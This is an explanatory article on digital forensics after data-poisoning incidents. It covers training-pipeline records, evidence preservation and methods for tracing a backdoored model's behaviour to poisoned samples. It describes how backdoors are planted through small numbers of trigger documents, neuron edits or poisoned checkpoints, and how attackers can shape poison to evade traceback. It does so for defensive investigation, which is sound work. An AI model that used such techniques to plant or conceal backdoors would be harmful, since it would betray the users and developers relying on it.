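# Digital forensics after a data-poisoning incident: tracing where training data came from and how a model changed

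## What an investigation must establish, and from which records

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the machine-learning model trained on it misbehaves. Digital forensics means collecting and studying evidence from computers so that an outsider can check the result. When an organisation finds that one of its models is poisoned, somebody has to work out which data caused the damage and how it got into the training set. Researchers call this work AI forensics, although, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) note in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, much of the literature uses the same name for using AI as a tool in ordinary investigations.

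Most of the evidence about a poisoned model is in its training records, because investigators can learn little by inspecting the model directly. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time, and no single weight can be traced to a single document.

### The pipeline and its records

A training pipeline is the series of automated steps that turns raw data into a working model. First, a web crawler, a download script or a contractor's upload brings files in. As they arrive, a well-kept pipeline writes an ingestion manifest, which lists each item's source, the time of retrieval, a short fingerprint of its content and the job that fetched it. Filtering scripts then remove duplicates, spam and unwanted languages, and they usually rewrite what they keep, for instance by stripping the markup from web pages or cutting long documents into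 pieces. The records left by this step are the filter's settings, the version of its code and, in careful teams, a list of what it dropped. Where the data needs labels, people or other models label each item with the answer the model should learn, and the labelling software records the account name, the time and any later correction.

A training job reads the data in small batches, in an order that depends on a random seed, and adjusts the model's weights after each batch. It leaves a configuration file, the seed, a log of how the error fell, and a set of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights (often with the rest of the training state) saved at successive points in the run. At the end, someone picks a checkpoint to release. A continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD) system, which automatically tests, builds and releases code and models, puts the checkpoint into service and logs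 the tests, the approval and the time. The serving system then logs requests and answers. The lineage is the recorded chain of steps from source data to training set and from one model to the next. Investigators spend much of their time reconstructing steps that nobody recorded.

Most current language models are trained in several stages, each on different data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, fine-tuned them on examples of instructions and tool use, trained them on human preferences between answers, and finally trained them on command-line tasks whose results a program could check. The data for each of these four stages has a different origin, and any of it could be poisoned.

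### Forms of poisoning, and what can pass for it

Backdoors give investigators the most trouble. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, and says backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. Ordinary testing therefore tends to miss them. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model of the same size. Cruder poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything or wrong about one subject, is usually found sooner because users encounter it without a trigger.

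Attacks on labelled data divide further by whether the label is wrong. In a dirty-label attack on a system that learns to recognise road signs, somebody adds a small yellow square to photographs of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". Anyone who looks at the photograph and the label together can see the mistake. In a clean-label attack, the label stays correct, and the attacker alters the photograph so slightly that a reviewer still sees a stop sign but the model learns a false association. Wrong labels point the investigator to the labelling step, or to whoever could edit its output, and relabelling the data will expose many of them. Relabelling does not expose a clean-label attack, which requires control only over the content at its source. The distinction applies loosely to pretraining text, which has no separate labels, because some poisoned text looks out of place on the page while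 some reads as ordinary prose.

A backdoor in a model does not prove that anyone poisoned its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers could backdoor a capable agent (a model that takes actions such as running commands) by editing fewer than ten neurons, without using any training data. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, wrote that nobody had yet seen the technique used in the wild. The damage can also come from a compromised component. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) treats supply-chain attacks, which pass compromised files to downstream users, separately from data poisoning. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, of Microsoft's security research and red teams, discussed in *Trained to betray* how both poisoned datasets and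 poisoned checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, in which a machine runs an attacker's commands. A team that downloaded its starting checkpoint from someone else therefore has to examine that file as closely as its own data.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun add more possible causes to the list, including malicious text in the model's input, corrupted documents in a store that the model consults at run time, gradual drift, and harmful output from a model working as designed, without any attack. An investigator who assumes poisoning from the start skips the step of considering these alternatives.

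### How little poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of every size tested, even though the largest were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Until this study, published in late 2025, most research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after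 a trigger phrase. The researchers counted an attack as working if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase passed 200 by the end of training.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 per cent. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, the training set held some 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 98 per cent chance of finding no poisoned documents, and would have to read nearly 1.9 million for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. An automatic filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag about 155,000 clean documents along with any of the 250 it caught.

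Removing only some of the poisoned documents does not help much either. Suppose an attacker planted 500 documents and the investigator finds and removes half. On these results, the remaining 250 are still enough to poison a model retrained on the cleaned data. So the search has to be close to complete, and it has to start from something narrower than the whole dataset, either the bad output itself or a source, date or download job that the poisoned items share. Because there are only a few hundred documents, they may well have come in through one website or one upload, and an investigator who has identified a few can use the manifest to find the rest. That advantage is lost if the attacker spread them over many sites.

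The figure of 250 comes from tests of a simple behaviour and may not hold in every case. Anthropic cautioned in its account of the study that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Hu and colleagues have since tested a harder behaviour, in which an agent runs a command of the attacker's choosing, and found that the amount of poison mattered a good deal. When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, the most effective version worked on 92.7 per cent of test prompts in the largest model, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. With a different and weaker trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, still ten times as many as in the earlier study, the rate after all the later training was 1.4 per cent in a single run. Even that low rate could matter, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger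 many times.

A checkpoint can look clean even though the model has already trained on poison. In Anthropic's charts for the two largest models, the response to the trigger stays flat until the model has trained on somewhat over 100 poisoned documents, then climbs steeply. The delay was longer in the study by Hu and colleagues, where the poison went in during pretraining but the models showed little of the behaviour until fine-tuning on entirely clean data taught them the format of a conversation. An investigator who only compared the model before and after fine-tuning would have blamed the clean fine-tuning data. A later version may also pass a test even though it descends from a poisoned one, because Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

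### Five questions

Those traps are a reason to keep five questions apart and answer each from its own evidence.

An investigation must establish which training samples caused the model's bad output. Tracing the output back to those samples is called poison traceback, and the algorithms for it need the training data and usually the checkpoints as well.

An investigation must establish how the poisoned samples entered the training set, whether through a web page that changed before the crawler reached it, a contractor's file, or a public dataset that had already been tampered with. The main record for this is the ingestion manifest. The attack may have cost very little. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an estimate of about $60 to poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a public collection of image links, by changing what downloaders would find at the listed addresses. Anthropic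 says that attackers struggle less with the number of documents than with getting any particular document into the training set.

An investigation must establish who or what admitted the poisoned files to the training set. A named engineer may have approved the dataset. Just as often, a service account ran a scheduled job and a filter passed the files as designed. Version-control history and CI/CD logs record these steps, but an account name in a log does not by itself identify a person.

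An investigation must identify every model trained on the affected data and every model later fine-tuned from one of those, whether or not it misbehaves in testing. Investigators can determine this from lineage records where they exist.

An investigation must establish whether its records are reliable. Anyone who could write to the dataset may also have been able to write to the manifest. Records can also be wrong by accident, for example because a clock was misconfigured or logging stopped without anyone noticing. The answers to the other four questions depend on these records, so it makes sense to check each record before relying on it.

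### Digests and custody

Forensic work on AI systems follows the same four phases as older digital forensics: collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise their forensic model around these phases. Collection means finding and acquiring the evidence, and preservation means keeping it so that the investigator can demonstrate its integrity. Both depend on hashing. Analysis establishes what happened, and reporting presents the findings to those who must act on them, whether managers, regulators or a court.

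A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length digest from a file of any size. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing one comma in a hundred-gigabyte file gives an entirely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same one. If an investigator computes a dataset's digest on the day of collection and stores it safely, anyone can recompute it a year later and compare the two to see whether the file has changed.

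Digests have two limits in poisoning cases. First, a digest can reveal only changes made after it was computed, so a poisoned file that the pipeline hashed on arrival has a valid digest. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, likewise says that provenance records in general, including hashes, signatures and lineage, improve transparency but do not on their own establish that a system behaves safely. Second, digests match only identical data. If a filter strips the markup from a web page, the cleaned text has a new digest, and investigators can use digests to link the manifest entry to the training set only if the pipeline hashed the text again at that step and recorded both values.

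Chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. For a laptop, a form and locked storage are enough. For a checkpoint in cloud storage, the record instead covers who had access and, for each copy, which account made it, when and why, the source and destination, and the digest before and after. Analysts then work on a further copy and leave the preserved one untouched. A store of documents that the model consults changes as people add to it, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun accept that a snapshot shows it at only one moment. They also warn that a model may not repeat its behaviour on replay even when every file is intact, because its answers depend on random sampling, software settings and version. Investigators need to preserve those settings alongside the weights.

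### Who can reach the evidence

How much of this an investigator can do depends on their access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide into three levels. An investigator with white-box access, usually the developer examining its own system, has the weights, checkpoints, training configuration, data and the pipeline that produced the model. Grey-box access is limited to the deployment's serving logs, prompts, document stores and records of what an agent did. Companies that run somebody else's model have this level of access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the most common in practice and the one at which incidents most often first come to light. A regulator or outside response team typically has black-box access, which is limited to inputs, outputs and timing unless whoever holds the model agrees to provide more. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present these levels as idealised. Real access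 is patchier, and an investigator may have the weights but no training data, or logs without the corresponding prompts.

An invented case illustrates the difference. A financial advice firm uses an assistant from an outside provider, and over several weeks the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider can trace the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The firm can establish that a suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that its policy checks ran as configured, but it cannot see the poisoned examples. By the time the regulator investigates, the provider has updated the model. The provider, the firm and the regulator can therefore each defend a different conclusion about the same incident.

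### The order of volatility

Investigators have long collected the most short-lived evidence first, a sequence called the order of volatility. The usual list, from the internet guideline RFC 3227, runs from processor state and memory down to disks and archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a nine-step version for AI systems, which they offer as a framework that nobody has yet tested across real investigations. The table gives their order and shows how each layer helps when investigators suspect poisoned training data.

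| | Layer, most volatile first | What it contains | Use in a poisoning case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory | Working values on the AI chips | Very little; new requests overwrite it |
| 2 | Assembled context window | The full text given to the model for one request | Whether a trigger was present |
| 3 | Network and tool traffic in transit | Requests, answers and outgoing calls | What the model did next |
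| 4 | Host memory | State of the serving software | Possibly, which model file was running |
| 5 | Serving and inference logs | Past requests, answers and routing | When the behaviour began, and in which version |
| 6 | Retrieval store | Documents the model looks up at run time | A rival explanation to test |
| 7 | Agent traces and memory | Saved records of an agent's actions | The extent of the harm |
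| 8 | Checkpoints and weights | The trained model at various points | Which versions carry the behaviour |
| 9 | Training data, pipeline and lineage | The data and the process that made the model | Which samples, and how they entered |

The evidence in the bottom row decides a poisoning case, but it is also the evidence the injured party can least often reach. The paper calls this an inversion, because the evidence that lasts longest and explains most usually remains with the original developer, while the customer who suffered the harm has logs, if anyone turned logging on. The developer's evidence is hard to obtain because training data is a commercial secret and may contain personal information, the parties may be in different jurisdictions, and there is no standard procedure for providers to disclose it. So far, the law has done more to improve access to the evidence in the middle of the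 table. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic recording of events, which gives a customer better logs but no view of the training set. Sometimes the developer cannot reach the bottom-row evidence either, because it started from another company's model or bought its data ready-made.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise collecting the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if the durable material might reveal more. That order is sound when the cause may lie in the last request, but it needs correcting for poisoning. Poison may have entered months before anyone noticed, so the current contents of a chip's memory add almost nothing. The "stable" layers can also lose evidence, because although disks keep their contents, scheduled programs in a working company delete old data every night.

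### What to freeze first

Investigators spend most of the first hours of a poisoning investigation switching off automated processes, starting with those that delete data. These include scripts that purge raw downloads after filtering, storage rules that remove files after a set age, and jobs that clean up intermediate datasets. A raw download may be the only surviving copy of a web page as the crawler saw it. Privacy law requires some of these deletions, so a lawyer should review the order to stop them, and the order should name the data it covers.

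Stopping checkpoint rotation is just as urgent if any related training is still running. To save space, training software commonly keeps only the last few checkpoints and overwrites the oldest. A job that saves a checkpoint every hour and keeps five will, within an afternoon, overwrite every checkpoint from before the poison took effect. Investigators need those early checkpoints to narrow down when the model changed, and can recover them only by repeating the run.

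Investigators should next save logs that are due to expire. Systems delete their logs on different schedules, and the CI/CD log that connects a dataset to a training job may be gone long before the dataset is. Investigators should list each system's next deletion date and export the logs in that order. Automatic retraining and releases should also stop, since both replace the evidence with something newer. Engineers should hold off on repairs too, because deleting suspicious files from the dataset or removing the bad model's weights destroys evidence. They can take the model out of service as long as they keep an intact copy. If an outside web page is suspected, somebody should capture it immediately, because its owner can change it at any time.

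The investigator copies and hashes each item and enters it in the custody record only after that. A firm that rents its model has fewer processes it can turn off itself, so it should write to the provider instead. The letter should ask the provider to keep the weights, the fine-tuning data and the training records, and to state which version of the model answered the firm's requests on the dates in question. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise asking early, since the provider may replace the model before anyone has examined it.

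## Finding the training samples behind a bad behaviour

Once the data, weights and checkpoints are safe, an investigator can begin poison traceback. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues named this problem and published the first method for it in *Poison Forensics* (2022). Later researchers have borrowed from their method or compared their own methods with it. It works on classifiers, which are models that give each input one label from a fixed list. The investigator needs the model, the full training set, and one misclassified input with the wrong label the model gave it. The investigator doesn't need to know the type of attack or how many samples the attacker planted, but the method assumes that the attacker controls no more than half of the training data.

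### Why investigators test groups

After an ordinary break-in, investigators often draw a causal graph that links each system event to the events before it. Such a graph does not help with a training run, because every sample moves the weights a little and so has some link to the bad output. Removing samples one at a time and retraining does not work either. A dataset of a million samples would need a million training runs, and most of them would show nothing, because a backdoor usually depends on many poisoned samples together. If an attacker planted 5,000 and the investigator removes one, the other 4,999 still produce the same behaviour. Testing every combination of samples is not feasible because there are far too many.

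Shan and colleagues therefore test samples in groups, and they look for groups that the attack can do without. Let D be the full training set and D₁ a group within it. Let F be the model trained on D, and F⁻ the model trained on D with D₁ taken out. The attack input is xₐ, and yₐ is the wrong label that the attacker wanted. The loss ℓ is low when a model gives that label a high probability. The method treats D₁ as innocent if

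ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

or in words, if the model is at least as sure of the attacker's label without the group as with it. The reasoning is that poison teaches the model something the clean data does not. Taking away clean data leaves the poison with a larger share of the training set, so the attack should work as well as before or better, whereas taking away poison should weaken it.

Shan and colleagues support this with a proof that, when the inequality holds on average over attack inputs, the remaining data contains at least as high a proportion of poison as the original set. For real training on a finite dataset, the proof assumes a convex loss, one with a single valley, which neural networks do not have. The case for the test therefore rests on experiments. In one of them, the original model's loss on the attack input was 0.09. Removing an innocent group lowered it to 0.02, while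 removing a poisoned group instead raised it to 6.91.

### The loop

The method first computes a gradient for every training sample. A gradient is a list of numbers giving the direction and distance each weight would move in one step of training. Here, the step is artificial and pushes the model towards a "no knowledge" answer for the sample, with equal probability on every label. To save time, the method uses only the weights in the model's last layer, and for large models only a random 1 per cent of those. Samples from which the model learned similar things have similar gradients, so the gradients of poisoned samples tend to lie close together even when the samples look like clean ones.

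A standard clustering algorithm then splits the samples into two groups according to their gradients. Retraining the model without a group would be the ideal way to test it, but this is slow, so the method approximates it by unlearning. It trains the existing model a while further to give the "no knowledge" answer on the group and the right answer on everything else. It then checks the inequality. If the loss on the attack input has not risen, the group is clean, and the method removes it from the suspects, splits the remaining samples in two, and repeats. When it can no longer split or remove anything, the samples left are the suspected poison.

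The first round also helps establish whether poisoning happened at all, which comes before traceback. A model trained on clean data can still make ordinary mistakes or be fooled by inputs an attacker has crafted. In both cases the error depends on fine details of the whole model, so unlearning either group of training samples disturbs the error and the method finds nothing to discard. For each of five datasets, Shan and colleagues tested 100 crafted inputs from each of four such attacks, along with 100 ordinary errors. The method attributed none of these errors to poisoning.

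### How well it worked

The main experiments covered nine pairs of attack and dataset, each with 1,000 successful misclassifications. In the four dirty-label pairs, 10 per cent of the training data was poisoned. BadNet stamps a small yellow square on images, Trojan uses a trigger that the attacker optimised, and the physical backdoor uses photographs of people wearing glasses. The clean-label attacks used much less poison. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew make changes too slight to see, so that the model misclassifies one chosen image, and the malware backdoor disguises malicious programs as harmless ones. In the table, precision is the share of flagged samples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned samples that the method flagged.

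| Attack | Dataset | Poison in training set | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | CIFAR10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11.2 |
| BadNet | ImageNet | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 142.5 |
| Trojan | VGGFace | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 208.9 |
| Physical backdoor | Wenger Face | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2.1 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19.2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202.0 |
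| Witches' Brew | CIFAR10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21.4 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194.3 |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 57.7 |

These times are for a machine with a single graphics card. Shan and colleagues also tried influence functions, an older statistical technique that estimates the effect of one training sample on one prediction. On BadNet with CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, its precision and recall stayed below 69 per cent. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs, it had not finished after 15 days on four cards. They also adapted four existing defences for traceback. One of these, Spectral Signatures, looks for statistical outliers in how the model represents its training data. It had 95.3 per cent precision on BadNet with CIFAR10 but only 43.2 per cent on the physical backdoor and 2.1 per cent on the malware one. Such defences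 rely on assumptions about what poison looks like in general, whereas traceback starts from an attack that has already succeeded.

Recall was a little lower on the physical backdoor, so the researchers tested whether the missed photographs mattered. When they removed those photographs and ran the attack again, its success rate fell by 0.08 per cent on average, compared with 1.02 per cent when they removed the same number of poisoned photographs at random. The missed samples therefore contributed little to the attack. But an investigator cleaning a dataset does the reverse, removing the samples the method found and leaving the ones it missed. The face dataset held only 762 photographs, so this would leave about two poisoned ones. On ImageNet, missing 0.9 per cent of the BadNet images leaves more than 1,100 behind, and the experiment does not show whether those could rebuild the backdoor on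 their own.

The researchers also tested the method against an attacker who knows it in full and can read all the training data. Adjusting the poison so that its gradients resembled those of clean samples cut the Trojan attack's success from over 99 per cent to 28 per cent, while traceback precision fell only to 95.9 per cent. Making the gradients even more similar stopped the attack working at all. Adding harmless decoys to fill the gap between poison and clean data had much the same effect. When the poison was split into two clusters, the Trojan attack still succeeded about 98 per cent of the time, but traceback had precision and recall of around 97 per cent. Shan and colleagues left one problem unsolved. An attacker could craft the misclassified input itself so that the method traces the attack to an innocent data supplier, so they want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts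 on it.

### What these figures mean for a very large dataset

On a very large dataset, traceback has the same problem with false alarms as an automatic filter. In the BadNet test on ImageNet, 10 per cent of the 1.28 million images were poisoned, or about 128,000, and the method found 99.1 per cent of them. Its precision was also 99.1 per cent, which means it flagged about 1,150 clean images, or 0.1 per cent of all the clean ones. If the same rate applied to a billion documents containing 250 poisoned ones, the number Souly and colleagues needed, the method would flag a million clean documents. Even if it caught all the poisoned ones, they would make up only one in 4,000 of the documents flagged.

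That is only an illustration, because the error rate may change when the poison becomes rarer. In the Bullseye Polytope test on ImageNet, only about 128 images were poisoned, and the reported precision implies that roughly one innocent image was flagged in the whole dataset. At that rate, a billion documents would yield about 700 false alarms, which a team could read in a few days. These experiments don't show which figure is more accurate for web text, since the largest dataset had 2.6 million images and no attack involved language.

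### Repairing influence estimates

Influence functions performed poorly partly because of a flaw that other researchers soon found a way to correct. Most influence estimates compare the gradient of a training sample with the gradient of the bad prediction, and Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) started from this idea in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. If both gradients point the same way, training on the sample pushed the model towards that prediction. An estimator called TracInCP multiplies the two gradients together at each of a series of saved checkpoints and adds up the results. But the product depends on the length of the gradients as well as their direction, and a sample's gradient shrinks as the model learns it. Models tend to learn poisoned samples quickly and very well, so these samples' gradients soon become tiny, and the estimator ranks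 the samples that caused the attack among the least influential.

Hammoudeh and Lowd found that existing influence estimators can miss the training samples responsible for a prediction, even in a test designed to be unrealistically easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, and added 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled "aeroplane". Networks trained with those images classified every new zero as an aeroplane, while the answers of networks trained without them were close to chance. Yet none of the four existing estimators consistently ranked the added zeros among the five most influential samples, and influence functions picked out photographs of frogs instead.

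The remedy is to divide each gradient by its own length, so that only direction counts. The resulting score, gradient aggregated similarity or GAS, is

GAS(z, ẑ) = Σₜ (ηₜ / b) · ⟨gₜ(z), gₜ(ẑ)⟩ / (‖gₜ(z)‖ ‖gₜ(ẑ)‖)

where z is the training sample, ẑ the bad prediction, gₜ the gradient at checkpoint t, ηₜ the learning rate at that point and b the batch size. The long fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they have nothing to do with each other.

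To clean a dataset, Hammoudeh and Lowd remove the samples with abnormally high scores, retrain, and repeat until the model classifies the attack input correctly. One of their four tests used a small language model, with 125 million parameters, that classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. From a training set of 67,349 clean sentences and 50 poisoned ones, the procedure removed 99.6 per cent of the poison and 0.02 per cent of the clean text, or about 13 sentences. It removed 98.4 per cent of the poison in a speech-recognition attack and 87.6 per cent in an image backdoor. On a clean-label image attack it found only 65.1 per cent, because it stops as soon as the model classifies the one known attack input correctly. That is probably enough for an investigator to trace where the poison came from, but not enough to produce a clean training set.

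GAS can also help an investigator who suspects poisoning but has no confirmed bad output. The investigator scores a batch of ordinary inputs and looks for any that depend on unusually many highly influential training samples. This identified the attacker's targets almost perfectly in three of the four attacks. Hammoudeh and Lowd expect it to work less well if there are very few poisoned samples, or if poison makes up around 10 per cent of the data and no longer stands out. Attackers can also optimise an attack to keep its GAS scores low. When the researchers did this with the clean-label image attack, it became less successful, but in one version the cleaning procedure removed only 17.5 per cent of the poison before the model classified the known target correctly.

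### Unbalanced data and many contributors

Both methods had been tested mainly on datasets with similar numbers of examples under each label, which is rare in real data. Work on federated learning exposed this weakness. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes in weights to a central server. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes FLForensics, a system for identifying which participants sent harmful changes. It scores each participant by how much its updates made the attacker's label more likely on the attack input.

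Used alone, that score flags honest participants as malicious. A participant whose data contains many pictures of dogs will push the model towards answering "dog" for any input, including an attack input that the attacker wants labelled "dog". FLForensics therefore computes a second score using an unrelated input, which can be random noise, with the same label. Honest participants with many dog pictures score high on both, while malicious ones score high mainly on the attack input. In tests on 15 combinations of dataset and attack, typically with 20 malicious participants out of 100, FLForensics classified every participant correctly in 11. At worst, it wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the honest participants or missed one in eight of the malicious ones.

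Jia and colleagues then adapted FLForensics to ordinary training on a single dataset by treating each sample as a participant. They used 20,431 CIFAR10 images with very uneven numbers per label, put a trigger on 10 per cent, and aimed the attack at a label that already had many examples. The method of Shan and colleagues found all the poisoned images but also flagged 18.9 per cent of the clean ones. That meant about 3,500 clean images were flagged alongside some 2,000 poisoned ones, so precision had dropped from over 98 per cent to about 37 per cent. A detector built on GAS did no better, flagging 19.1 per cent of clean images, although the inventors of GAS had expected trouble at this poison level. FLForensics wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent. An investigator can use the same idea with little extra work by checking which samples also look influential for a harmless input with the same label,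 and treating those as less suspicious.

When several suppliers contributed data, the investigator may care more about which supplier is responsible than about individual samples. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for groups, such as hospitals, that train a model together under encryption without showing each other their data. It computes a GAS score for every sample and scores each data owner by the average of its highest few (32 in most of the image tests), because averaging over all of an owner's samples would hide a handful of poisoned ones. The system also saves compressed gradients at checkpoints during training, so traceback is possible later even if the owners have deleted the data.

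In tests with ten data owners, one to four of them malicious, UTrace identified more than 95 per cent of the malicious owners in BadNet attacks and wrongly flagged at most 0.02 per cent of the innocent ones. It did badly on clean-label attacks such as Witches' Brew, where it identified a single malicious owner half the time and none of the malicious owners when there were four. Even so, the owner it ranked first was always malicious, so an investigator could still use the ranking as a good lead, but not as proof of guilt.

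Rose and colleagues also found a weakness in methods that depend on unlearning. If two owners contribute the same poison, unlearning either owner's data leaves the other's copy in place, so the attack still works and both owners look innocent. Approximate unlearning can also fail when attackers add random label errors to their poisoned images. In that test, a method that unlearned one owner at a time caught 22 per cent of malicious owners when there was one and none when there were four, while UTrace caught at least 95 per cent. Shan and colleagues' loop groups samples by gradient, regardless of who supplied them, so it might well put duplicated poison in a single group. But it uses a similar approximation to real unlearning, which an attacker could target.

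### Language models

Traceback is harder in language models, partly because it takes so much computation. GAS requires a gradient for every training sample at every checkpoint it uses. A large language model is usually trained on most of its text only once, so computing those gradients at a single checkpoint takes about as much work as the original training run. Computing gradients only for the last layer, as Rose and colleagues do, avoids most of the backward pass and reduces the computation to roughly a third.

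Fine-tuning sets are small enough to avoid these problems, and tracing works very well on them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes RepT, a method that uses the model's internal representations of a text and their gradients instead of the gradients of its weights. The researchers poisoned 5 per cent of 5,000 instruction-and-answer examples by adding the token "TY" to the front of the instruction and changing the sentiment of the answer. Given a prompt that triggered the backdoor, RepT identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100 per cent precision. Methods that compare weight gradients did poorly because the poisoned examples were so similar to the clean ones. But the test had only 4,750 clean examples to separate from the 250 poisoned ones, whereas a pretraining set has a hundred million or more documents.

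Researchers can now estimate the influence of pretraining data on large models, but the estimates are not yet dependable enough to establish that a particular document is to blame. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), researchers have scaled influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Developers who kept their checkpoints can apply estimates of this kind long after training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimated the influence of individual training examples on the Pythia models, a public family with up to 12 billion parameters and 154 saved checkpoints per model, without retraining. The study examined which kinds of text contribute most at each stage of training. Tracing one bad output to its cause is a different task, though it would use the same checkpoints.

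An influence score measures how strongly the trained model would respond if a document counted for slightly more. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that for neural networks the score does not predict what would happen if the developer deleted the document and trained again, because the mathematics behind that interpretation assumes a strictly convex loss. A high score is therefore a reason to examine a document, but showing that the document caused the behaviour takes a further test.

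Sampling can also miss the poisoned documents. *Under the Influence* (2026), which tested influence functions on small GPT-2 models, scored only a sample of the training text and acknowledged that it might have missed examples that would change the result. That risk is tolerable in a study of grammar like theirs, but if a corpus held 250 poisoned documents, a 1 per cent sample would contain only two or three of them. The paper also found that interactions between examples played a considerable part even in behaviours chosen because they seemed to depend on particular examples. Interactions are likely to matter more for poisoned documents, which work as a group.

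Some newer methods start from the model's output and measure its effect on the training samples. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model slightly towards the text it produced, then slightly away from it, and measure how the loss on each training sample changes. If training towards the bad output also makes a document easier for the model to predict, the two are probably connected. This method did better than earlier ones on measures of influence, and measuring a loss takes less compute than calculating a gradient, but the model must still be run over every suspect document. Berdoz and colleagues call the question of which training data most influenced an output "a fundamental open problem", which is a fair description for whole pretraining corpora.

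### Searching the text directly

Text search is the one approach that already works on the largest training sets. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match a language model's output. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Finding a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary, and doubling the corpus adds only about one step to the search. The system finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the training data, retrieves the documents that contain them, and ranks those documents with BM25, a standard formula that favours documents sharing rare words with the query.

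Exact matching finds only identical text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace, an exact-matching tool, on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure that rewards ranking the true source near the top. Each new name broke the match, and the short fragments that remained occurred in many unrelated files.

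In a backdoor case, searching the corpus for phrases from the prompt is often more useful than searching for the output. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned produced fresh gibberish, which will not match anything in the corpus, but every poisoned document contained the trigger phrase. An investigator who has a prompt that triggers the behaviour can count how often each short phrase in it occurs in the corpus. An odd phrase that appears in a few hundred documents out of a billion deserves attention, particularly if the same strange text follows it each time. The search should cover both pretraining and fine-tuning data, since Hu and colleagues found that poison from pretraining may show its effect only after clean fine-tuning.

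Searching for a string of words will not find every trigger. In one of the attacks on film reviews that Rose and colleagues tested, the trigger was a style of writing. A match is also weak evidence of poisoning by itself, because a security researcher's article about an attack might quote the trigger too.

A tracing method can alternate between searching for candidate files and checking them. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), which traces insecure suggestions from code-writing models back to training files, compares several methods, including RAGForensics, which was designed for document stores. For each report of a bad output, RAGForensics retrieves a few candidate files, checks them, sets aside those it confirms as poisoned, and searches again until the remaining candidates are all benign. Because this loop examines only a small part of the corpus, it avoids most of the million false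 alarms in the ImageNet illustration, but it cannot find a poisoned file that the search does not retrieve.

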